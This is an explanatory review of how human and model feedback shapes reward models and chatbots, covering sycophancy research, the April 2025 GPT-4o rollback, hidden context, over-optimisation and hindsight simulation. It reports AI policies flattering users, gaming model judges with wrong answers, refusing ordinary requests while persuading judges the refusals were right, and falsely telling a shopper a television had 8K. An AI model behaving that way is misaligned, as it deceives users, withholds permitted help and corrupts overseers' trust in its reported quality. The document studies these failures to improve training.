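*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) measures harm more clearly. Novices tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. Those who used a highly sycophantic chatbot did poorly because it reinforced their misconceptions and they relied on it too much. Most users said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy, so a developer could hardly have learned about it from their approval.

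People may choose a flattering chatbot without thinking its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Raters may therefore choose a different chatbot when asked which they would rather talk to than when asked which gave better advice.

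How a chatbot disagrees might also matter. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested versions of one model with different instructions. A firm version was told to stick to its judgement unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the firm version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. But people who discussed policy questions with the firm version rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. They may have objected to the disagreement or to how the chatbot expressed it, and the study can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues did vary warmth separately in one experiment, and it made little difference to how people rated the replies.

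Making a chatbot more sycophantic doesn't always make people like it more. Naveed and Fain found that neither of their sycophantic versions got significantly better ratings than the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. People found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic than usual, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. The ordinary chatbot already tended to favour whatever people were inclined to do, but it still improved their accuracy on tasks with a right answer.

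These findings are consistent if people dislike criticism but want only a limited amount of praise. In the third experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the supportive chatbot endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial models do, while the comparison chatbot criticised them. Users' approval seems to rise as models go from critical to ordinarily agreeable, then level off or fall as they become more agreeable still. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary models may already be too agreeable. The ordinary model tested by Naveed and Fain agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would score 50%.

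### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened.

The update used feedback from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an additional reward. OpenAI had thought this useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the buttons, so they probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this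 hasn't been proven.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the update with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before launch. The company decided to trust users' positive reaction. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

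The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, and their complaint, though vague, turned out to be better evidence. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

Prendergast's model suggests that thumbs-up clicks are especially risky as a reward. The user who clicks also wrote the message, which often shows exactly what they think. Agreeing with the user brings less reward from paid raters who don't share the user's opinion.

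### Saying less

A pharmacist who knows about the blood thinner might say only "Take paracetamol, not ibuprofen, because of your blood thinner." A longer answer that adds advice about water, rest, screens and when to see a doctor might look more thorough to a rater, who can't see what the pharmacist considered and left out. But the person with the headache has to find the one sentence that matters in the longer answer, and it may come at the end, like the warning in the weight-loss answer.

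Franzone and colleagues included pairs in which the more concise answer was the right choice. Skywork-Reward chose it only 37% of the time for questions and 39% for summaries. Another specialist model, SFR-Judge, chose it 98% and 85% of the time, so a preference for length is not inevitable. The ordinary language models in the same comparison also tended to choose shorter answers, but this was a result of the scoring method. The researchers added up the log-probabilities of every token in an answer, and each extra token lowers the total.

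Reward models may penalise brevity more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the majority preferences of human raters with those of reward models on length, heavy formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one example, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the reward models chose a vague one that covered many points superficially. The researchers describe this preference for breadth over depth as a common failure. If so, hiring better raters won't fully solve the problem, because the designer also has to check what the reward model learned from them.

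An answer can also be too short. The original ibuprofen answer is short because it leaves out the risk to people on blood thinners. An instruction to prefer shorter answers would reward that omission, so raters need to ask whether the missing material would have changed what the person should do, as a warning about blood thinners would and padding would not.

### When approval tracks good judgement

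Approval works much better when raters notice the relevant fault. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants had a list of requirements beside each recommendation. Afterwards, the researchers pointed out each broken requirement and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 92% for those who said they hadn't. Some may have misremembered, but the difference is large. It suggests that most people will reject a flawed answer if they see what is wrong with it.

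It also helps if raters have no stake in being told they are right. Cheng and colleagues tested AI models on forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. People who imagined themselves in similar disputes rated supportive replies more highly. For such questions, a designer could ask raters who was at fault before showing them the replies. Asking them to choose the reply the user would like best encourages the bias the designer is trying to avoid.

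Sometimes the designer wants to know how a person reacted, such as whether they found a reply comforting or an explanation clear. Approval becomes less reliable when the same label also has to cover whether the advice was sound. Some users judge advice only after acting on it, which raises different problems because luck affects the result.

In the headache example, raters are most likely to reward the model for asking about other medicines if they know that ibuprofen is dangerous for some people and can see how the conversation continues. They should also see the case where the person says they take nothing else. The right reply is then probably "ibuprofen is fine, take it with food", and raters should mark down a model that keeps asking questions or adds a page of warnings.

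## Turning labels into a reward when context is hidden

The reward can be wrong even when raters have the medication list and understand it. If the reward model is given only the question and the answers, it has to score a recommendation of ibuprofen the same way for everyone who asks about a headache.

How much this matters depends on how far each answer helps or harms. Suppose the two answers have these values:

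| Asker | Share of askers | Value of ibuprofen | Value of paracetamol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no blood thinner | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Takes a blood thinner | 20% | −10 | 1 |
| Average | | −1.2 | 0.84 |

Raters choose the better answer for each asker, so ibuprofen wins 80% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, ibuprofen therefore scores log 4, or about 1.39, higher than paracetamol. But ibuprofen does harm on average, and giving everyone paracetamol would be much better. A policy that tailored its answers to the list would average 1.0.

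### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes the general case where a reward model lacks something the raters knew. It proves that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to another one.

The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. If the scores fit as well as possible, nudging the score of one answer up or down can't improve the fit. With the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens exactly when the scores predict as many wins for that answer as it really had. For an answer A, adding up over every possible opponent C, the condition is

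sum of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(C)))) = sum of P(A preferred to C)

where an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The left side rises with r(A), and it is the same function whichever answer A is. An answer with more real wins must therefore have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

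The Borda count uses an answer's rank for each asker and ignores how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. For an asker on a blood thinner, ibuprofen ranks below paracetamol whether it would cause a serious bleed or just work slightly less well.

The Borda count averages over opponents, so it also depends on what else raters compare. Suppose they also see four harmless but weak suggestions, such as lying down in a dark room, each worth 0.5 to everyone. Paracetamol beats these every time, and ibuprofen beats them 80% of the time. Paracetamol then has a Borda count of 0.78 and ibuprofen 0.75, so paracetamol ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about either drug. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this kind of voting rule can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wanted ibuprofen to win could claim that paracetamol is worse than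 lying down.

### When comparisons recover the average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Hidden context must change each answer's value by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution for every answer. The shape of the distribution must also meet a mild technical condition. Ordinary carelessness might come close to this. The blood thinner doesn't, because it changes ibuprofen's value by 11 points and paracetamol's by only 0.2, so the distributions differ, and the changes aren't independent because one fact causes both.

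Borda count can rank a worse answer first even when most raters prefer the better answer in every pair. In a counterexample from the paper, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in each pair. But because 90% of people prefer B to C, B's Borda count is 0.60, above A's 0.57.

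Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. In the headache example, if ibuprofen were worth 0.9 to people on blood thinners instead of −10, it would average 0.98 and be the better answer to give everyone. Raters would still prefer paracetamol for those people and ibuprofen for the others, so the labels would not change.

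Inconsistent raters can reveal more about how much is at stake. So far the raters have chosen the better answer every time. If they instead followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values above as scores, they would pick ibuprofen only 55% of the time for people without a blood thinner, because the two answers are close in value. For people on a blood thinner, they would almost never pick it. Ibuprofen would then win only 44% of the labels overall, and paracetamol would rank first. A designer can't count on this inconsistency, because a pharmacist who knows that ibuprofen works slightly better for a certain headache will choose it every time, and a more reliable choice gives less information about how much is at stake.

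Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit can be lost when users differ but each chooses in this noisy way. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained policy achieves. Values run from 0 to 1, and a number s describes how sharply users distinguish between answers. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

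(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

in some situation. At s = 5, where users pick an answer worth 0.2 more about 73% of the time, this comes to 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only 40% of the achievable value. For large s, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with s when the developer limits drift from the starting model.

Gölz and colleagues find that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the theoretical minimum. It drops the scores and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. This improves the worst case but wouldn't help with the original headache labels. If there are only two answers and 80% of labels favour ibuprofen, the method would always recommend ibuprofen, because no other policy beats that one.

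### Recording how much is at stake

A more direct remedy is to ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. They fitted the reward model to the amounts by least squares, which makes the gap between two answers' scores equal to the average amount. In the headache example, raters would offer 0.2 for ibuprofen in 80% of cases and 11 for paracetamol in 20%. The average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 11 = −2.04, which is the difference between ibuprofen's average value and paracetamol's.

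The raters said that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, which suggests that the amounts are more than noise. The first model was likely to have some advantage, since only it had trained on the kind of figure being predicted. Also, nobody paid the amounts they named, and a rater who doesn't know how dangerous a bleed can be will name the wrong amount.

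Response times may provide similar information without an extra question, because people tend to decide slowly when two options are close. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that a reward model could adapt to unfamiliar preferences when it was given response times as well as choices, but not from choices alone. Long answers also take longer to read, so a developer would have to separate reading time from hesitation.

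Even with a perfect record of the stakes, the policy can only learn to recommend paracetamol to everyone, which averages 0.84. To gain the remaining 0.16, it would need information about who takes a blood thinner.

### How training magnifies a small lean

For two answers, the formula for the optimal policy shows how a small majority among raters becomes near-certainty in the policy:

new odds = old odds × (odds in the labels)^(1/β)

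so at β = 0.1, training raises the odds in the labels to the tenth power. This explains the result for the mixed pool in which 44% of labels favoured the expert answer. The odds in the labels were 44 to 56, or 0.79, and 0.79 to the tenth power is about 0.09, so the expert answer fell from 50% to about 8%.

The table compares this case with the headache example, where every rater is right about their own asker and 20% of labels favour paracetamol.

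| Drift penalty β | Expert answer, with 44% of labels | Paracetamol, with 20% of labels | Average value in the headache example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | −0.18 |
| 1 | 44% | 20% | −0.79 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6% | −1.08 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.1% | −1.20 |
| 0.1 | 8% | under 0.001% | −1.20 |

In the headache example, the reward rises with each row down the table while the real value falls. A good starting model offers only limited protection. If 44% of labels favor the expert answer and β = 0.1, the starting model would have to give that answer 92% of the time for the trained policy to give it half the time.

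The same arithmetic helps when the majority is right. If raters preferred paracetamol in 56% of the labels, as the inconsistent raters would, the policy would recommend it 92% of the time at β = 0.1.

### Over-optimisation

We have assumed so far that the reward model fits its labels perfectly. Real reward models also make errors of their own, which a policy can exploit if training goes too far.

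The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

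They also tried a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Here the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a / 2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers fitted the curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

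Random error explains part of this pattern. If a score equals real quality plus an independent error that varies as much as quality does, only half of any increase in score is real. Real quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score, so the observed fall must have another cause, such as larger errors on unusual answers.

Larger reward models and more labels both raised the gold score. A stricter drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't raise the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

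Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given number of labels can support. With M comparisons and a drift limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(K, log M)

The reasoning is that training resembles picking the best of many random draws. The labels only contain information about the answers raters compared, and the expected best of M draws grows very slowly with M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 41%. The drift limit should grow in proportion to log M, since a tighter limit wastes labels and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

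In both studies, the labelling model received the same text as the reward model, so no context was hidden and more labels brought the reward closer to the truth. In the headache example, more labels would only give a more precise estimate of ibuprofen's 80% win rate.

Training with a model judge can also teach a policy to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that were given the solution but no answer key. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in every combination for which Wang recorded it. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% as the acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100%. One accepted solution was correct until the final step,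 which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Stronger judges did less damage, and with the best one accuracy did not change. For comparison, Wang also trained the policies on the true answers, which improved the larger one by about 5 points but brought no clear gain for the smaller one. The weak judges therefore explain the smaller policy's collapse, but not its failure to improve. The experiments used no drift penalty, so a typical training run might go wrong more slowly.

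In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests, using judges trained to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also provided the gold score. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, policies earned nearly the top score from their judge while their gold scores collapsed. Bigger judges delayed this, but neither a drift penalty nor rubrics written by the larger model prevented it.

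One policy trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that persuaded judges the refusal was right. The gold score had kept rising, so these judges seemed to have solved the problem until the researchers read the answers. The policy did this in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected, and it also scored very well on a public writing benchmark with a different judge. The same risk applies to every experiment that uses a model as the gold standard, including those by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, because the gold score won't reveal the failure if the policy fools the gold model.

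Judges can also make a policy too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes policies that refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge doubted answers of that kind. Using a panel of judges doesn't fix this if they all share the same doubt.

### Reward models that report a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a normal curve with a mean m and a spread σ, and the predicted chance of a preference is

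P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting works as before. A wide spread suggests that an answer's value depends on something missing from the text. The other version spreads the probability over ten fixed score levels.

To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole collection, they calculate

r² = variation in mean scores / (variation in mean scores + average σ²)

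An r² of 1 would mean that the text explains all the variation in value. The test used a public set of preference labels from Anthropic, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The standard each rater used is hidden context if the reward model doesn't receive it as input.

| Labels used for training | r² with a normal curve | r² with ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
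| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the standards lowered r² in both versions, as expected. But an r² of 0.53 corresponds to mixed labels in one version and a single standard in the other, so r² is only useful for comparing collections under the same version. The test was also easier than a real search for hidden context. In the original data, the type of question revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard.

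A developer can also use the spread to make training more cautious, by ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on both standards scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-level version did so in 32% when it ranked replies by their mean score, but in 13% when it used the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points below the ordinary model's.

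For the headache question, labels that compare only the two answers can't determine the spread, because a small gap with a small spread predicts 80% just as well as a large gap with a large spread. Comparisons with the weak suggestions would help, since paracetamol always beats them and ibuprofen sometimes loses to them. The reward model could then learn that ibuprofen's value varies more, but not how bad the worst cases are. The method is most useful for flagging the answers with the widest spreads, so that a designer can ask raters what they knew that the text doesn't mention.

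### Giving the reward model the context

If the developer has the medication list, the obvious fix is to store it with each label and give it to the reward model. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues show in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that the total error is at most the error in judging answers when the context is known plus the error from assuming the wrong context. Supplying the real context removes the second error, so the developer only has to worry about how well the reward model uses that context.

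To test that, the researchers built more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer changes with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs facts about nutrition, while a student in a business competition needs economics. A reward model that saw no context chose correctly 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The same model scored 86.7% with the context and 98.5% after further training on such examples. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and the researchers say the instructions it was given made them rather easy. The contexts also make fairly plain what the person wants, whereas a reward model that sees only "warfarin" in a medication list has to work out why that matters.

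The policy also needs to see the list. Suppose raters are unanimous for each kind of asker. Bradley-Terry fitting then scores ibuprofen higher by some gap g for people not taking a blood thinner, and paracetamol higher by about the same gap for people taking one, because equal agreement produces equal gaps. If 80% of askers take no blood thinner, a policy that can't see the list gets on average 0.8g − 0.2g = 0.6g more reward by recommending ibuprofen. It therefore learns to recommend ibuprofen even to people taking a blood thinner, for whom that answer is harmful, although the reward model ranks the answers correctly for every asker.

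Supplying context doesn't guarantee that a reward model will use it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement and found that reward models' scores barely changed. Altering the numbers in a solution or breaking up its reasoning changed the scores much more. The scores seem to have depended mainly on whether a solution was internally consistent. A reward model that makes so little use of the question may make just as little use of a medication list.

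Reward models can also use context for the wrong purpose. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that predict a user's next choice from past ones. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those past choices, so that they described a user with the opposite tastes, about 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the history, since adding it raised their accuracy on the training data from about 50% to over 97% in one test, but they had probably learned shortcuts, such as recognising users by the topics they ask about. The researchers' own method updates a few of the model's internal weights from each past choice, and improved accuracy over earlier methods by up to 5.9 points.

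A policy can misuse context too. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a stored preference and two situations, only one of which called for following the preference. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee elsewhere another time. The assistants handled both situations properly in only 4–18% of pairs. When they failed, it was usually because they followed the preference in both situations. A model graded the responses, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a high failure rate.

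A developer can check for this before training by replacing the warfarin on the medication list with a harmless vitamin and keeping everything else the same. The reward model's preference should switch from paracetamol to ibuprofen. Pairs of cases like this are also good examples for training the reward model, because it can't get both right without using the list.

### Weighting raters by skill

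Context isn't the only thing a stored label can omit. If it doesn't identify the rater, a pharmacist's label on a question about medicines counts the same as anyone else's. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, represent skill by adding a number s to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with s = 0 chooses at random, and a rater with a high s nearly always picks the better option. The value of s can differ between questions, so the same person can be an expert on medicines and a novice on tax.

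The researchers tested the idea with four simulated raters, each skilled in a different part of a simple control task. Sending each comparison to the most skilled rater, instead of a random one, raised the average final score from 396 to 756 for balancing a pole on a cart and from 259 to 890 for making a figure walk. The results for the pole varied widely between runs. The program was also given every rater's exact skill, information the researchers acknowledge no real project would have.

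A developer who already has labels from both experts and lay raters can instead give the expert labels more weight. In the mixed pool, experts supply 10% of labels and choose the expert answer 80% of the time, while lay raters choose it 40% of the time. Counting each expert label three times raises the expert answer's share from 44% to 50%. Counting it five times raises the share to 54%, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 then gives the expert answer about 85% of the time, compared with 8% when all labels count equally.

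A developer can weight raters by their accuracy on questions that specialists have already settled, provided those questions cover the same subject as the labels. Agreement with the majority is not a safe basis for the weights. In this pool, the majority favours the wrong answer, so lay raters agree with it 60% of the time and experts only 20%. Weighting raters by agreement would give the experts less weight and make the reward worse.

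The formula also treats an unskilled rater as a noisy one. Lay raters who choose the expert answer 40% of the time aren't guessing, which would give 50%. Setting their s to zero stops them from doing harm, but finding out why they prefer the other answer might reveal something the experts missed, such as an explanation that is hard to follow.

Weighting raters by skill can't fix the headache labels at the start of this section, because every rater was right about their own asker. Giving more weight to the raters who chose paracetamol would improve the reward, but only because they happened to see people on blood thinners. Each label needs to be recorded with the asker's medication list or with how much was at stake.

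## Judging advice by its results

People usually approve of advice before anyone knows how it turned out, as they probably did with most of the thumbs-up clicks in the GPT-4o episode. Feedback on results comes after the outcome is known. If advice leads to a harmful drug interaction, a confident tone won't prevent the patient from bleeding, and people can notice the bleed without understanding the interaction. The bleed may even reveal that the patient was taking a blood thinner nobody had mentioned.

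The results of advice depend partly on luck, and some take years to arrive. It is unethical to give real people bad advice to see what happens, which is one reason to simulate the results instead.

### Showing raters a simulated result

A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict its results, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which involves simulating what happens next and showing it to the rater before asking for a judgement.

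The main test is set in an online shop. The customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and in some cases wants the cheapest one that has it. The shop's chatbot can read a table of prices and features for three products, but the customer can't. A language model plays the customer, talks to two shops' chatbots and chooses the one that gave better service. It chooses either without learning how the purchase turned out (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the product it bought has the feature (simulated results).

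A purchase scores −1 if the product lacks the feature. Otherwise, its score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1. Buying nothing scores 0. The table shows the results for a small model, Llama 2 7B. Satisfaction is also measured from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
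| After a result simulated by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In one case, a table listed two televisions with 8K resolution, for $1,860 and $1,438, and a third for $1,010 whose resolution it didn't specify. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 one had 8K, while a chatbot trained on simulated results recommended the $1,438 one.

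Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and again afterwards.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
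| Regret rate (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they saw the results. The task was artificial, since the researchers assigned each person's requirement and nobody spent their own money. But the study shows that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in the quality of advice.

### What depends on the simulator

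Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees enough of what happens will choose almost as if they had seen everything. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the events after step N can change the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short simulation can therefore miss most of a delayed harm. The theorem covers the length of the simulation, not its accuracy.

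The researchers argue that a simulator's mistakes give the policy no reason to deceive anyone, provided the simulator doesn't read the conversation. A chatbot might persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim can't affect the output of a simulator that never sees it. This helps, but an inaccurate simulator can still reward bad advice. If it doesn't account for blood thinners, it will always predict a good outcome from ibuprofen, and the policy will learn to recommend ibuprofen even to people who take them, without misleading anybody.

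This problem was unlikely to appear in the shop, because a product table can show whether a television meets the requirement. The result of replacing the large simulator with the small one is therefore weak evidence of how well a simulator would work for medicine. The researchers also compared the simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios. It preferred the same shop as the majority every time, which supports the simulated preferences but not the simulated results.

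Raters may also need to know what would have happened with different advice. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on simulated results said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gives the rater full information, which would expose this kind of omission.

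### Outcome bias

Once people know a result, they tend to judge the decision by it, even if they also know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In the first experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery for a man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

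Seven of the eight students asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, yet those seven showed the bias too. In another experiment, a person chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated this choice lower if they learned that the gamble would have paid off, even though a roulette wheel had determined the gamble's outcome.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Decisions that ended well scored 1.78 and those that ended badly scored 0.68. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it shouldn't still gave higher scores after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Telling raters to ignore luck is therefore unlikely to be enough. It is safer to record their judgement of the advice both before and after they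 see the result.

Results can still be legitimate evidence, and they are most informative for raters who know little about the case. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge can learn something from a bad outcome about what the decision-maker knew. If a person bleeds after taking ibuprofen and the rater can't see their medication list, the rater has some reason to suspect that the chatbot overlooked something. A rater who has the list and knows the risk learns much less from the bleed.

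Hindsight can also set an unfair standard. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) compared AI advice about 800 students with a rule based partly on their final results. Eight weeks into the course, the rule called for no action for 70% of students, but GPT-4o recommended action for 73%. A model judge gave high scores to fluent recommendations to act, so it missed this apparent excess of caution. But Atkinson devised the rule, and some students who later passed without help may have seemed at risk in week eight.

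### When averaging removes luck

Luck matters less when there are many results. Suppose good advice succeeds 70% of the time and poor advice 50%, and a rater compares one result of each. The good advice alone succeeds in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of comparisons, and the poor advice alone in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. The other 50% are ties.

Over 100 comparisons, the good advice wins 35, loses 15 and ties 50 on average, and the chance that it doesn't win more than it loses is less than 1%. If the designer drops the ties, the good advice wins 70% of the labels, and RLHF with a small drift penalty β then trains the model to give it almost always. Outcome bias should therefore do less harm when a model is trained on thousands of results than when someone reviews a single case.

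Averaging wins doesn't help when the harm is rare and large. Suppose careful advice always pays 0.9, while reckless advice pays 1 in 99% of cases and −1,000 in the other 1%. Reckless advice wins 99% of comparisons, but its average is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

As with the headache labels, more comparisons won't reveal this. Recording the payoffs solves the problem only if the sample includes a disaster. In 100 cases there is a 37% chance of seeing none, and reckless advice then looks better on average too. It takes 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

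A simulator that shows the rater one result per answer has the same weakness. A better one would show the range of possible results with their probabilities. The probabilities needn't be very accurate when the stakes are this unequal, because careful advice has the higher average result unless the estimated chance of disaster is below about 0.01%, a hundredth of the true figure.

### Accountability for process or outcome

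Organisations face a similar choice between judging people by how they work and judging them by what they achieve. Psychologists call these process accountability and outcome accountability. Laboratory research has mostly favoured process accountability. According to the review in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), people who had to answer for outcomes stuck with failing investments more often and thought in less complex ways.

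The advantage of process accountability seems to depend on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability improved judgement in relatively simple tasks but not in complex ones where the meaning of one fact depends on another. Drug interactions are an example of such dependence. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) state their finding in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

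Chang and colleagues criticise the earlier experiments for using stable tasks that people finished in a single session. They instead ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, for following good forecasting practice, for both or for neither. The accuracy group received the same guidelines as the practice group but made better forecasts, and its lead grew over time. But the practice group shared knowledge more effectively, which made others more accurate. People accountable for both made better forecasts than the practice group and shared knowledge more effectively than the accuracy group.

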